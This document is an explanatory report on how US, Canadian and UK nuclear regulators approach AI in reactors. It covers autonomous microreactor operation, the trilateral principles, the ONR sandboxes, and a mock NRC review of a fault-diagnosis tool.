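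Companies developing microreactors want to go further, largely because of cost. Filling four positions around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training. A crew of 20 paid $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the crew would add about 50 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. A 5-megawatt reactor running as often produces about 39,000 megawatt-hours, so the same crew would add about $100 to each, probably too much for most customers.

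Westinghouse has promoted its eVinci microreactor as capable of autonomous operation. NRC staff told the commissioners in 2020 that some microreactor developers were considering remote and autonomous operation, and treated it as a subject that might need a policy decision.

### The proposed microreactor rule

The NRC's main response so far is Part 57, which it proposed on 1 May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. In its summary of the proposal, the NRC says applicants could include design features and operating programmes for "off site or autonomous operation". One licensed operator might be able to oversee a fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine, whereas a Part 55 licence covers only one facility.

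Two other features in the NRC's summary could matter for AI. Applicants could use quality assurance programmes approved by industry instead of Appendix B, which would otherwise govern any AI in safety-related equipment. They could also adapt regulatory definitions if the safety analysis of their design justified it. For instance, a developer might propose a narrower definition of "controls", so that fewer of the AI's actions needed a licensed person. The NRC would have to agree, but it would be considering the safety of one design, and the developer would not need an exemption. The NRC expects the rule to save between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, mainly through fewer exemption requests and faster reviews.

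How an autonomous reactor would satisfy the NRC is less settled. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explained that the agency asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous operation, with comments due by 15 June. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline gives 26 January 2027 as the planned date of the final Part 57 rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that, at the end of October, a different rule, on reactor designs that other departments have already authorised, was the first major reactor rule the NRC had completed under Executive Order 14300. Until Part 57 is final, a developer can't rely on it, and the operator provisions could still change.

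If Part 57 is on time but the contractor's report on autonomous operation is late, the NRC will allow applications for autonomous reactors before it has worked out how strictly to treat them. That may be manageable for a simple reactor with an ordinary automatic controller, but it would be a bigger problem if the first applicant wanted an AI to run the plant.

The rules for existing plants may change too. The NRC lists another rulemaking that would amend Part 50, which contains the staffing table, and Part 55. It plans to issue the final rule on 31 March 2027. The rulemaking covers many subjects, so its scope alone does not show that the NRC intends to reduce control room crews.

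### Should the rules require a person?

The argument for relying on the reactor is that an operator can add little to the safety of a plant that stays safe on its own. A microreactor contains far less radioactive material than a large plant, and some designs would lose their leftover heat to the surrounding air without pumps. When the NRC announced Part 57, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said these designs had "very simple safety cases", with little complex equipment that has to start in an emergency, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 19 No. 17*. The proposal would let developers analyse the worst conceivable accident instead of a long list of possible ones. If even that accident did little harm off the site, it would be hard to justify requiring four licensed people on every shift.

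People can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, and part of the core melted. The fourth condition for a self-reliant plant therefore covers human mistakes as well as human help.

This argument depends on the reactor's design, though, and gives no reason to think that AI is a good operator. If physics keeps the plant safe whatever the controller does, a much simpler controller would also be safe, and the NRC would not need to know much about how well an AI performs. The argument doesn't apply to today's large reactors, whose safety analyses rely on operators to act in some accidents. An AI there would have to be shown to do those tasks at least as reliably as the crew, and that evidence doesn't exist yet.

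The argument for keeping a human operator is strongest for events the designers didn't foresee. A passive cooling system works only while the plant is in the condition its designers assumed. If a flood buried the air ducts in mud, somebody would have to notice and send a crew to clear them. An AI might notice too, but the same flood could damage its sensors, and an attacker who took over the AI could hide the problem. A person with a separate source of information is a useful check against both sensor damage and an attack, although someone who only watches a screen for months may become complacent.

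A remote operator could do much of this, so it supports requiring a responsible person more strongly than it supports requiring that person to be on site. The remaining weakness of remote operation is the connection to the plant. If it fails, the plant must either shut itself down or be safe to leave running until someone arrives, and a developer would need to show which applies.

In an emergency, a licensee may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no action the conditions allow would be enough. Under Part 53, a senior operator or a generally licensed operator must approve the departure first, even at a self-reliant plant. A reactor with no operator would need either a design that never required such a decision or a new rule on whether an AI could make it.

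## What do the US, Canadian and UK regulators agree on, and what has each done itself?

Most of the AI that plant owners are considering would work alongside operators rather than replace them, and the NRC, the CNSC and the ONR broadly agree on how to make that safe. In September 2024 they published joint principles, but they have not agreed on any rules. The most important principle is that conventional equipment may have to protect the plant when the AI fails. The ONR has since discussed real proposals in detail with four companies, and the CNSC has developed a way to decide which new technologies to prepare for.

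### The status of the joint paper

The three regulators set up an informal relationship in March 2022 to learn about emerging technologies and found that they shared an interest in AI, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities* (2024). The CNSC had expected the joint paper in early 2024, but it came out on 5 September. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* described this as the first time regulators from different countries had produced such principles together.

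The joint paper has no legal force. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state in a disclaimer that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that any future rules or guidance would go through each agency's usual process. It therefore ranks below an NRC regulatory guide. A company could follow all the paper's principles and still not satisfy any of the three regulators.

Approval in one country doesn't carry over to the others. If the ONR accepted an AI system at a British plant, the NRC and the CNSC could each require their own assessment. The regulators intend to harmonise their approaches "to the extent practicable", so a vendor might be able to reuse its test results abroad.

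The principles fall under five themes: existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, the architecture of the system around the AI, its life cycle, and documentation.

### Use the simplest technology that will do the job

Engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as possible, because engineers can work out most of the ways a simple device might fail. If a water-level switch can reliably start an emergency pump, a neural network that does the same job adds unknown ways to fail and no benefit. The regulators accept that AI may be the wrong choice for some jobs. Where AI offers something a simple device can't, they suggest using both, so that the simple device stops an unforeseen AI failure from causing harm.

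The regulators also expect older protections to remain useful, including redundancy (having more equipment than the job needs) and diversity (using different designs for the same job). Diversity matters more for AI, because copies of one model share its flaws.

How much an AI failure matters depends on the job. In some applications the consequences would be so serious that a licensee would struggle to justify using AI at all. In others, AI could clearly reduce the danger. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. Workers would receive less radiation if AI could do this work for them. The AI might damage the cabinet, but that risk could be negligible compared with the benefit, as long as the designers had planned how to recover.

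### Trust, complacency and handover

Operators have good reason to trust their instruments because they can memorise the logic of a control circuit and compare a doubtful gauge with others that measure the same thing. Neither method helps much with an AI model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The regulators foresee that operators may either second-guess everything the AI does or assume that it is always right and stop checking.

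Complacency is likely to be worse with a good system than with a bad one. Suppose an AI makes five recommendations per shift and one in 500 is wrong. An operator would see a wrong one about once every 100 shifts, after accepting hundreds of good ones. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study that the ONR commissioned from a British safety consultancy, adds that people may learn to trust an AI on easy cases and then rely on it in hard ones. But an AI sensor that keeps raising false alarms may lead them to ignore a real one.

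If the AI controls equipment, its designers also have to decide who notices that a person needs to take over, how control passes to that person, and when it may return to the AI. Adelard compares the operator with the safety driver in a self-driving car, who is useful only if they notice danger in time to stop. A person who can't do that may be there mainly as a "liability sink", someone to hold responsible afterwards.

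The regulators suggest displays that show the AI's uncertainty, alarms for questionable performance, and training in how to recognise failures. Adelard is sceptical about the displays because a model's confidence score is at best an approximation, and operators should not treat it as the probability that the answer is right. Adelard also does not think that current methods of explaining an AI's output are correct and understandable enough to help operators. A separate conventional instrument is probably a better check than any information the model gives about its own reliability.

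Another option is to let the operator decide first and have the AI raise an alert only if its result differs. Adelard thinks this could reduce mistakes in complex or monotonous tasks, with the operator still making the final decision. But operators might come to rely on the AI to catch their errors, and gradually lose their skills. The three regulators want plants to consider keeping a minimum level of qualification for any job that AI assists.

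### Boundaries, monitoring and modules

The regulators use "architecture" to mean how the AI interacts with the wider system. Designers should limit the data the AI receives and what it can do with its output. For example, if an AI adjusts a pump's speed, a conventional controller could ignore any request below 80% or above 100%. If every speed in that range is safe, the plant can rely on the controller and needs to trust the AI much less. A model that only predicts maintenance could receive data through a one-way link, so that it cannot send the pump commands.

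Monitoring should cover both the AI and the plant. The licensee might track the model's error rate, watch for attempts to manipulate it, and compare the model's representation of the plant with actual physical conditions. Tight boundaries make this easier because there is less to monitor.

The regulators also see advantages in dividing an AI system into modules with one function each, since engineers can then trace a fault to a particular module and contain it. Modules are easy to reuse, which can be a disadvantage. The regulators give the example of a camera system trained to detect fires in an auxiliary building and then installed in a room with safety-related equipment. Different lighting or steam in the air could make it miss a fire, even though it had worked perfectly in the first building.

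### Drift, retraining and the shortage of standards

The three regulators warn of data drift, which is also among the NRC's technical considerations, and of model drift, in which the model no longer represents what it is supposed to predict. For example, a new lubricant might change how quickly a given level of vibration wears out a bearing.

Retraining can correct either, but it can also introduce new errors. The model may overfit, learning the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the result, so it expects almost any change to the training process to require complete revalidation. With conventional software, engineers can usually show that a small correction does not affect the rest of the program.

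Developers have few nuclear AI standards to guide them. In 2024 the three regulators thought such standards were unlikely in the near future, and recommended starting with existing standards for nuclear software, such as IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2. Several AI standards now exist outside the nuclear industry, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. But Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) concluded that AI standards were still not mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing an installed system.

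More standards may not solve the problem. Standards for conventional software help engineers find and remove faults at each stage of development, because engineers can trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. They can't do this for most trained models, so following a standard is weaker evidence of how the finished model will behave.

### An AI adviser in the control room

The regulators illustrate their approach with a company that wants an AI to help its reactor operators make decisions. Such an AI might, for example, read the plant's instruments during a disturbance and recommend which emergency procedure to follow. No standard covers such a system, so the regulators would expect the company to find the closest existing standards, identify what they leave out, and add protections for the remaining risks.

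The company would first work out how important the adviser is to safety. IEC 61226, one of the standards that the regulators list, sorts functions into categories by their importance to safety. The company would then turn to the software standard for that category, which is IEC 60880 for category A, the most important functions, and IEC 62138 for categories B and C. Other documents on the list cover cybersecurity and control room design, including NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for reviewing displays and controls.

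The next step is a gap analysis. The software standards would apply easily to the code that runs the model and draws its screen, but meeting them would not show whether the model had learned to choose the right procedure. Display guidelines could help a reviewer judge whether the recommendation was easy to read. They would probably be less useful for judging whether operators would trust it too much.

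The company would then look for ways to cover the gaps, using AI or conventional systems. Ordinary software could restrict the AI to a list of approved procedures and blank the screen whenever a sensor failed. The company could require operators to confirm on conventional gauges that a procedure's starting conditions applied. A second AI could check for unfamiliar combinations of readings, but the company would have to justify that AI too.

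The obvious risk that remains with these protections is that the AI recommends an approved procedure for the wrong accident. The software wouldn't block this, so only the operator's check could catch the error. An AI adviser may therefore be hard to justify even though it can't operate the controls. Adelard puts AI in control rooms in the third and last phase of its plan for the UK, with a timescale of three to ten years.

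### Why safety may have to come from outside the AI

The regulators make their central argument under the theme of documentation. A licensee has to document why its system is safe, and for conventional equipment this usually includes how often the equipment is likely to fail. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Testing alone can't make up for this, because an AI system has far too many internal states to test adequately. A licensee that can't establish how reliable the AI is may have to rely on the systems around it instead.

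This would solve a practical problem for risk analysts, who may have a failure probability for a conventional limiter but none for the AI. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that nuclear risk assessments model specific failures and give each one a probability. Suppose the limiter on the pump fails to block a dangerous request once in every 10,000 attempts. If the AI makes one dangerous request a year, about one will get through every 10,000 years, and the analyst can work this out without knowing why the AI made the request.

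The licensee still needs to know what the AI can output, how a failure could spread to other equipment, and how uncertain the AI's performance is outside the laboratory. Otherwise, the licensee might put the limiter in the wrong place.

### Where the argument is weak

The AI's failure rate still matters even with a limiter. If the AI makes 1,000 dangerous requests a year instead of one, a limiter with the same reliability will let one through about every ten years. Because the AI's failure rate is unknown, so is the number of dangerous requests the limiter will have to block. A designer could have the limiter disconnect the AI after its first few bad requests, but would then need something else to run the pump.

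Limits also work best on simple outputs. A pump that switched between 80% and 100% every few seconds would stay within its limits but might still wear out. If an AI controlled ten valves, someone would have to show that every combination of permitted positions was safe. Adelard thinks such a demonstration is probably feasible only where the outputs are simple or something physically constrains the system, as when a robot can't leave an enclosed area.

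Tight limits can remove the reason for using AI. If conventional software could always identify the right answer, the AI would be unnecessary, so a limiter can normally identify only the dangerous answers. Adelard observes that even a random number generator could be safe behind such limits. A licensee therefore also has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative.

A more serious problem is that a limiter can block a harmful action but can't take one that the AI missed. If an AI overlooks a crack in a weld, there is no dangerous output to block. A second inspection might find the crack, but if people have to inspect every weld again, the AI saves little work. The regulators' argument applies least well to detection tasks such as weld inspection and equipment monitoring, which are much of what the industry wants from AI in the near future.

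### Have the premises changed since 2024?

The regulators' claim that no method existed was probably too broad even in 2024. Testing a model on a random sample of cases gives an estimate of its failure rate, if the sample resembles the cases the model will handle in use. It is hard to show that resemblance, and to collect enough cases when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Researchers have since made such estimates more systematic.

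*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a neural network in a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate how component failures combine into a system failure. The network detects signs for an aircraft's emergency braking system, and the analysis treats each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the network misses 1% of images and the system fails after three misses in a row, independent misses would cause a failure in one in a million three-image sequences. The rate could be closer to one in a hundred if glare hides the sign in all three images.

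*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification test based on sampling. The test requires an acceptable failure rate and a range of input disturbances, such as a certain amount of noise. The tester samples within that range and determines, with a known chance of error, whether the network meets the target, without having to see inside it. This method quantifies failure, but the certificate does not cover disturbances outside the range.

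Rare events remain the biggest obstacle. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warned that statistical guarantees can miss them and are hard to use when reasoning about systems that combine AI with traditional software. The nuclear regulators recommend such combined systems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still lists major limitations of traditional testing when applied to machine learning, including the lack of a reliable rule for when to stop testing, and criticises several newer methods for ignoring the statistical nature of AI.

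In March 2026, Adelard judged that an AI component could not yet be as reliable as conventional software. It called the difficulties of specifying and testing AI "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. The premise about testing therefore still holds for demanding safety functions. The premise about quantification is too broad, because a developer can estimate the failure rate of a fixed model that does one task under well-defined conditions, though probably not to the level that a reactor protection system requires. For less critical jobs, a measured failure rate might be enough.

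### The ONR's sandboxes

The ONR began studying AI before the joint paper. It judges companies' safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles. In 2021, Adelard advised the ONR that these principles were strong but that the accompanying guidance would need interpretation for AI. In a 2024 paper on its approach, the ONR reported that no one in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to perform a critical safety or security function.

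ONR's main experiments have been regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies discuss a proposed use of AI before anyone applies for permission. The first was a pilot with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England. It examined two uses of AI, and the results were published in November 2023. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) calls it the world's first sandbox in nuclear regulation. Participants found that an AI's performance could change greatly when new data had a different level of noise, and that using several data streams could make it less sensitive to such differences.

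For the second, the ONR won £261,028 from a government fund (ONR, 2025). The project ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and the ONR published the findings in May (ONR, 2026). ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes proposals from four companies. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, were interested in inspecting welds. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, were interested in handling waste.

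| Proposed use | What the AI would do | Performance | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Find defects in radiographs and decide which ones need action | Target: detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews some of the results |
| Sludge | Judge how runny waste is from video of falling drops, and advise how far to fill a container | Target: judge at least two drops in every three correctly | Qualified staff make the decision |
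| Waste sorting | Pick out particular items that people now find by eye | Currently detects about 80%; the aim is to match the manual process, which puts nothing in the wrong category | A gamma detector without AI checks the items |

Moderate reliability, such as the weld target, is much easier to prove than very high reliability. A developer could meet the weld target by testing the model on 29 representative defects and finding them all. A model that detected only 90% of defects would pass less than 5% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The ONR noted that high manufacturing quality leaves few defects to learn from, so even 29 good examples may be hard to find.

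A model that just met the target could still miss one serious defect in ten. If a radiographer reviewed one in 20 of the films the model had cleared, they would see, on average, only one in 20 of the defects it had missed. Reviewing a sample can reveal that a model is getting worse, but it would catch few individual mistakes, so the safety case would have to rely on other layers of protection.

The developers had also trained and tested the models only on images that contained defects, so the tests couldn't measure how often a model would reject a sound weld. Too many false alarms would reduce the benefit, which the project estimated at about £20 million for a typical new plant.

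The ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing UK rules. But the finding rested on limited information and isn't a formal regulatory position, and a different team would assess any real application. Whether the systems could meet safety and environmental requirements would depend on their detailed design.

Some of the findings go beyond these proposals. A company remains legally accountable even if a vendor builds its AI, so it needs enough expertise to judge what it is buying. It may start with strict controls and relax them as it gains experience. The ONR also concluded that not every change requires full revalidation, which seems more lenient than Adelard's view. The two are compatible if the ONR meant small changes to the surrounding plant, but a company that wanted to retrain its model would need to know which view applied.

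The ONR plans to finish a handbook on sandboxes by the end of 2026 and to review progress with the companies in early 2027. Both sandboxes depended on competitive government grants, so the ONR is considering whether industry could pay for or run future ones. An industry-led sandbox could start when companies needed it, but the companies would also choose which questions it examined. The ONR is also chairing work on an International Atomic Energy Agency document about the safety and security of AI, which was still in preparation in April 2026.

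### Does the UK's goal-setting approach suit AI?

UK nuclear law mostly sets out what a company must achieve and leaves it to decide how. The central test is whether the company has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The ONR believes that this system accommodates AI better than one based on detailed rules, which take time to update as technology changes.

A UK company can compare the risks over the life of the plant of using AI and of not using it. Adelard thinks that an AI less reliable than conventional software could be acceptable if it removed a larger risk and the remaining risk was tolerable. For example, an AI that sorted radioactive waste might make some mistakes but spare workers from handling it.

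The company still needs evidence, and flexibility helps less with that. For computer-based systems, the UK expects evidence that the developers followed good practice throughout, as well as an independent examination of the finished system. According to Adelard, AI makes both harder to provide because there is little settled good practice and an independent examiner can often do little more than test the model from outside. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges industry complaints that ALARP can be hard to determine and demonstrate, even without AI.

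The UK also differs less from the United States than it seems to. SwRI found that most NRC regulations leave room for AI too, and that reviewers mainly lack criteria for judging it. The ONR has the advantage of having discussed such criteria with companies that have specific systems in mind, but its favourable verdict on the UK framework comes from a project it led.

A government taskforce reviewed UK nuclear regulation in 2025 and made 47 recommendations, all of which the government accepted in March 2026. Recommendation 41 is for a national programme to increase the use of digital technology, including AI, in the nuclear sector. In its corporate plan, ONR (2026) said the review pointed to a "radical reset" of the regulatory system.

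The UK government is giving the ONR a statutory objective to support the country's growth, climate and national security goals. It is also merging the ONR with the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The American Nuclear Society's *U.K. releases new plans to speed nuclear deployment* reported that the new body would have broader powers and would weigh risks rather than avoid them. The defence regulator took part in the weld project, so one organisation could eventually oversee similar AI for both submarines and power stations.

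For AI, these reforms probably affect the ONR's priorities more than its standard of proof. A growth objective gives the ONR a reason to spend time on new technology, and perhaps to be more willing to approve it, but it doesn't make a model's failure rate easier to measure.

Regulation may not be the main thing holding AI back. Adelard's first route map, drawn up in 2021, allowed one or two years for an initial phase of identifying gaps and challenges. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in that phase. Adelard expects the pace to depend on how much the industry wants AI and how fast the research goes.

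Adelard also suggested improving the joint paper's four-region model by considering whether anyone would notice a failure. For an AI with a minor effect on safety, it rates the risk as low if people or conventional monitors would detect the failure, and medium if they wouldn't. This would help with the AI weld inspector, because its worst mistake is to clear a defective weld, which would then look like any other cleared weld.

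### The CNSC's studies and its ranking of technologies

Morin, Gromek and Bounagui of the CNSC explain that Canada's framework combines prescriptive and performance-based requirements, and that licensees may propose alternatives. A Canadian plant could therefore suggest using AI where the usual method assumes a person will do the work, if it could show that the result was acceptable.

According to GCcollab, the Canadian government's wiki, the CNSC commissioned a contractor to review the literature and evaluate what information a company would need to demonstrate that its AI was safe. The contractor was also to consider the challenges for oversight and how regulators might use AI in their own inspections. The CNSC's *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications* gives a budget of $225,000 and dates of February 2021 to April 2023. The Centre for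 Regulatory Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Cases* lists what seems to be the same project, with the same budget but dates of November 2021 to March 2022.

The CNSC has to prepare for many technologies besides AI. It already had a triage process for judging whether a new technology was mature and feasible enough to evaluate further. At a conference in summer 2026, Baskey and Moss (2026) presented a more systematic method that ranks 30 technologies on four measures, including relevance to nuclear power and commercial viability. The rankings draw on expert judgement and, in part, on AI. They can help the CNSC decide where it needs expertise first, but a company with a particular AI system would still have to ask what evidence to provide.

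## What would the review of an AI system look like?

A review would probably start with a check that the application is complete, then focus on how the AI will behave once people at the plant rely on it. The NRC rehearsed such a review with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories, using a mock application for a system that diagnoses faults. It also has a real precedent from 2000, when it conditionally accepted software that monitors a plant's instruments. In both cases, the software only gives people information about equipment. Regulators have had much less practice with AI that takes actions itself, or with general-purpose language models.

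### The mock application

At the NRC's September 2025 workshop, Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) presented *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, which describes an application that Argonne wrote and Sandia evaluated. They also wanted to document a way of evaluating AI that both the NRC and the industry could use.

The application concerned the sodium purification system at Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. American Nuclear Society's *Argonne* (2026) calls the loop the largest US liquid metal facility for developing small and medium-sized components for sodium-cooled reactors. These reactors use liquid sodium instead of water to carry heat from the fuel. Oxygen in the sodium corrodes steel and can form solids that block narrow passages, so a purification system diverts some sodium through a "cold trap", which cools it. Cooler sodium can hold less oxygen, so sodium oxide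 crystallises inside the trap and cleaner sodium flows out. The crystals can eventually clog the trap.

Argonne's software shows staff which component or sensor has probably failed, but it doesn't open valves or change the flow. Vilim and colleagues describe the purification system as safety significant, so the software would probably be at Level 2 on the NRC's autonomy scale, where a person acts on advice that could affect safety.

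### From a mismatch to a list of likely faults

Engineers first calibrate a physics model of the purification system with training data and calculate how uncertain the model and the sensors are. The software then compares the model's predictions with live measurements. A difference of 5°C means little if the combined uncertainty is 4°C, but a lot if it is 1°C. Finally, a reasoning program called PRO-AID treats the significant differences as symptoms and ranks the faults that might explain them. It also uses a diagram of the pipes and instruments and a prior estimate of how likely each fault is.

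This last stage uses Bayes' rule:

P(fault | symptom) = P(fault) × P(symptom | fault) / P(symptom)

This example is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from Argonne. Suppose the model uses the pump setting and the amount of cooling to predict the flow through the trap and the temperature of the sodium leaving it. The outlet thermometer reads lower than predicted. The difference might be due to chance, the thermometer might be faulty, or the trap might be partly blocked, which would slow the sodium and let it lose more heat.

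| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of a cold reading if true | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | 97% | 1% | 0.0097 | 31% |
| The trap is partly blocked | 2% | 70% | 0.0140 | 44% |
| The thermometer is faulty | 1% | 80% | 0.0080 | 25% |

The software divides each product by their total, 0.0317, to get the last column. A blocked trap is now the most likely explanation, but its probability is still slightly below 50%.

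The flow meter can help settle the question. Suppose the flow reading is unusually low 80% of the time when a trap is blocked, and 1% of the time under either of the other two explanations. If the flow is low, the probability of a blocked trap rises to 98%. If the flow is normal, it drops to 14%, and the most likely explanation is that nothing is wrong.

The calculation assumes that, for any given explanation, the two readings go wrong independently. If an electrical fault disturbed both instruments, 98% would be far too high. A fault missing from the list can't appear in the ranking, because the software divides the full 100% among the listed explanations.

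A reviewer can check the physics and repeat the arithmetic by hand, so this is an easier test of a review process than a neural network would be.

### Is the application ready for review?

The first step of Sandia's two-step evaluation was to decide whether the safety analysis report was ready for review, using a table of five qualities and four levels. This step addresses the problem Dennis had raised of how to tell whether an application is complete.

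| Quality | Level 1: not addressed | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence, from a broad benchmark | Medium confidence, from tests on the specific task | High confidence, from tests with end users and strong estimates of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Some consideration | Significant consideration, which the user hears about | Continuous testing |
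| Transparency | Black box | Users have a coarse idea of how it works | Users have a useful idea | Users have an accurate idea |
| Safety and security | Unknown | Awareness of weaknesses, basic guardrails | Measured weaknesses, broad guardrails | Confidential, with high confidence in its integrity |
| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task |

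The table condenses one in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025). The model is designed to help users of any AI system decide how far to trust it. A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. Someone who knows the system well should do the scoring. In a licensing case that person might work for the applicant or its vendor, so the NRC would need to check the scores.

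The performance row grades how well people understand the AI's performance, not how well it performs. A detector that misses half of all faults could reach Level 4 if its developer had measured that miss rate thoroughly. A high score therefore suggests that a reviewer has enough information to begin, but it is not a reason to approve the system.

Vilim and colleagues did not set a passing score. Steinmetz and colleagues consider Level 4 an aspiration for most systems and think even Level 1 can be the right target for some qualities and uses. If the NRC adopted the table as a checklist, it would have to decide which levels each kind of application needs.

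### Scoring the sodium monitor

Vilim and colleagues gave no scores for the mock application, but the fuller criteria in the original table make it possible to roughly score two of the five qualities.

The sodium monitor probably starts at Level 2 for performance. That level requires a known result on a similar task, and Argonne's developers had already published work on diagnosing faults in a feedwater pump system. Level 3 requires a systematic evaluation on the actual task and at least one relevant estimate of uncertainty. Argonne had calculated uncertainties, but Sandia still had to ask how well the software performed on test data. A good answer would probably raise the score to Level 3. For Level 4, someone would also have to measure how well maintenance staff diagnose faults with the software's help.

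The software appears to reach Level 3 for transparency, because an engineer can see which reading disagreed with the model and how much this changed the probability of each fault. Level 4 requires tests showing that users understand the output accurately. The software would fail such a test if engineers saw "44%" beside the blocked-trap fault and concluded that the trap was blocked.

A neural network could score as well on performance but worse on transparency. Steinmetz and colleagues rated PhaseNet, a neural network that detects earthquake waves in ground sensor data, at Level 3 for performance and Level 2 for transparency.

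### What the reviewers asked

The second step was the safety evaluation, which covered the same five qualities in more depth. Sandia considered how each one affected the safety of the whole system, because a slightly less accurate model might make the system safer if, for example, it warned staff whenever its inputs were unfamiliar.

NRC reviewers question applicants through formal requests for additional information. Vilim and colleagues listed 12 questions that represent the themes of the requests in the mock review. Three are about method: how Argonne divided its data between training, tuning and testing, how the software performed on the test data, and how Argonne had verified the physics-based parts. Two are about the software's behaviour: how accuracy varies with each input, and what happens when someone removes a faulty sensor. The other seven are about deployment and operation.

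In the illustrative example, removing a faulty flow meter would leave only the temperature reading, and the software could not assign a blocked trap a probability above 44%. A licensee would therefore need to know which diagnoses it loses when each sensor is removed.

One of the deployment questions was how to set the threshold for detecting a fault. Suppose the software checks a temperature once a minute, and its normal errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If it flags every error larger than two standard deviations, it will raise about 66 false flags a day. At four standard deviations, it will raise one about every 11 days, but a real fault has to shift the reading twice as far before the software flags it.

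Sandia also asked how to choose the prior probabilities. Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright, which sells monitoring software, said at a May 2026 NRC meeting that bad or unreliable instruments cause most of the software's alarms (NRC, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring*, 2026). If the thermometer in the example had a 5% chance of being faulty instead of 1%, a faulty thermometer would become the most likely explanation for the cold reading, at 63%, and the probability of a blocked trap would drop to 22%. But a low flow reading as well would still raise that probability to 96%, so the choice of priors matters less when there is good independent evidence.

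Recalibration, another of Sandia's topics, can hide the fault the software is supposed to find. If a trap clogs slowly and engineers keep adjusting the model to match recent readings, the model will eventually classify a clogged trap as normal. A licensee would need a rule for when to recalibrate, and probably a separate check that the equipment is healthy before each recalibration.

The remaining questions were how accurate the software must be before deployment, whether its uncertainty estimates are right, how it decides that a sensor is faulty, and how it fits with existing maintenance procedures. The uncertainty estimates are the easiest of these to test. If the software gives a range that should contain 95% of readings, reviewers can check whether about 95 out of 100 fall inside it.

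### Lessons, and a missing report

The laboratories suggested that the NRC adopt the readiness table as a checklist, and noted that applicants can be more thorough if they know the criteria in advance. They also concluded that developers should think about deployment while still doing the research, and that reviewers should pay close attention to deployment. The seven deployment questions support this advice.

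They left the required accuracy to future work, recommending only that it depend on how the AI affects the safety of the system. For instance, a monitor that missed one fault in ten might be good enough if staff also tested the sodium for oxygen every week and a clogged trap took months to cause harm. The same monitor would be unacceptable if there were no other checks and the harm came within an hour.

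Vilim and colleagues expected to publish their report in early 2026. The NRC gave them 15 minutes to go through a draft at its symposium on 12 March. By early December, the NRC appears to have published neither the draft nor a final version, so applicants still can't see a complete set of questions and answers.

The exercise was also easier than a real review in some ways. Argonne was not selling the software or seeking permission to run a plant, so it had little reason to withhold unflattering results. Sandia led the evaluation, so the NRC's own licensing reviewers got less practice than if they had done it themselves.

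### The NRC's earlier review of instrument monitoring

The NRC faced a similar decision long before the current interest in AI. Plants traditionally calibrate their instruments by hand at each refuelling outage, although fewer than 5% need any correction. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a 2006 NRC report by University of Tennessee researchers, explains that unnecessary calibration can damage an instrument or leave it badly adjusted, while a faulty instrument can stay in service until the next outage.

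In 1998, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, asked the NRC to review a method of monitoring instruments while the plant runs. Software estimates what each instrument should read, and plant staff calibrate only those that have drifted. EPRI wanted generic approval, according to its *On-Line Monitoring* (2002). *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report* (Olshan, 2000) describes a two-day meeting in February 2000 at which EPRI and NRC staff discussed a draft of the evaluation.

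In July 2000, the NRC accepted the general concept but listed 14 requirements that a plant would have to address in a licence amendment before it could calibrate safety-related instruments less often. The NRC did not review or endorse either of EPRI's two algorithms, and let each plant choose its own algorithm.

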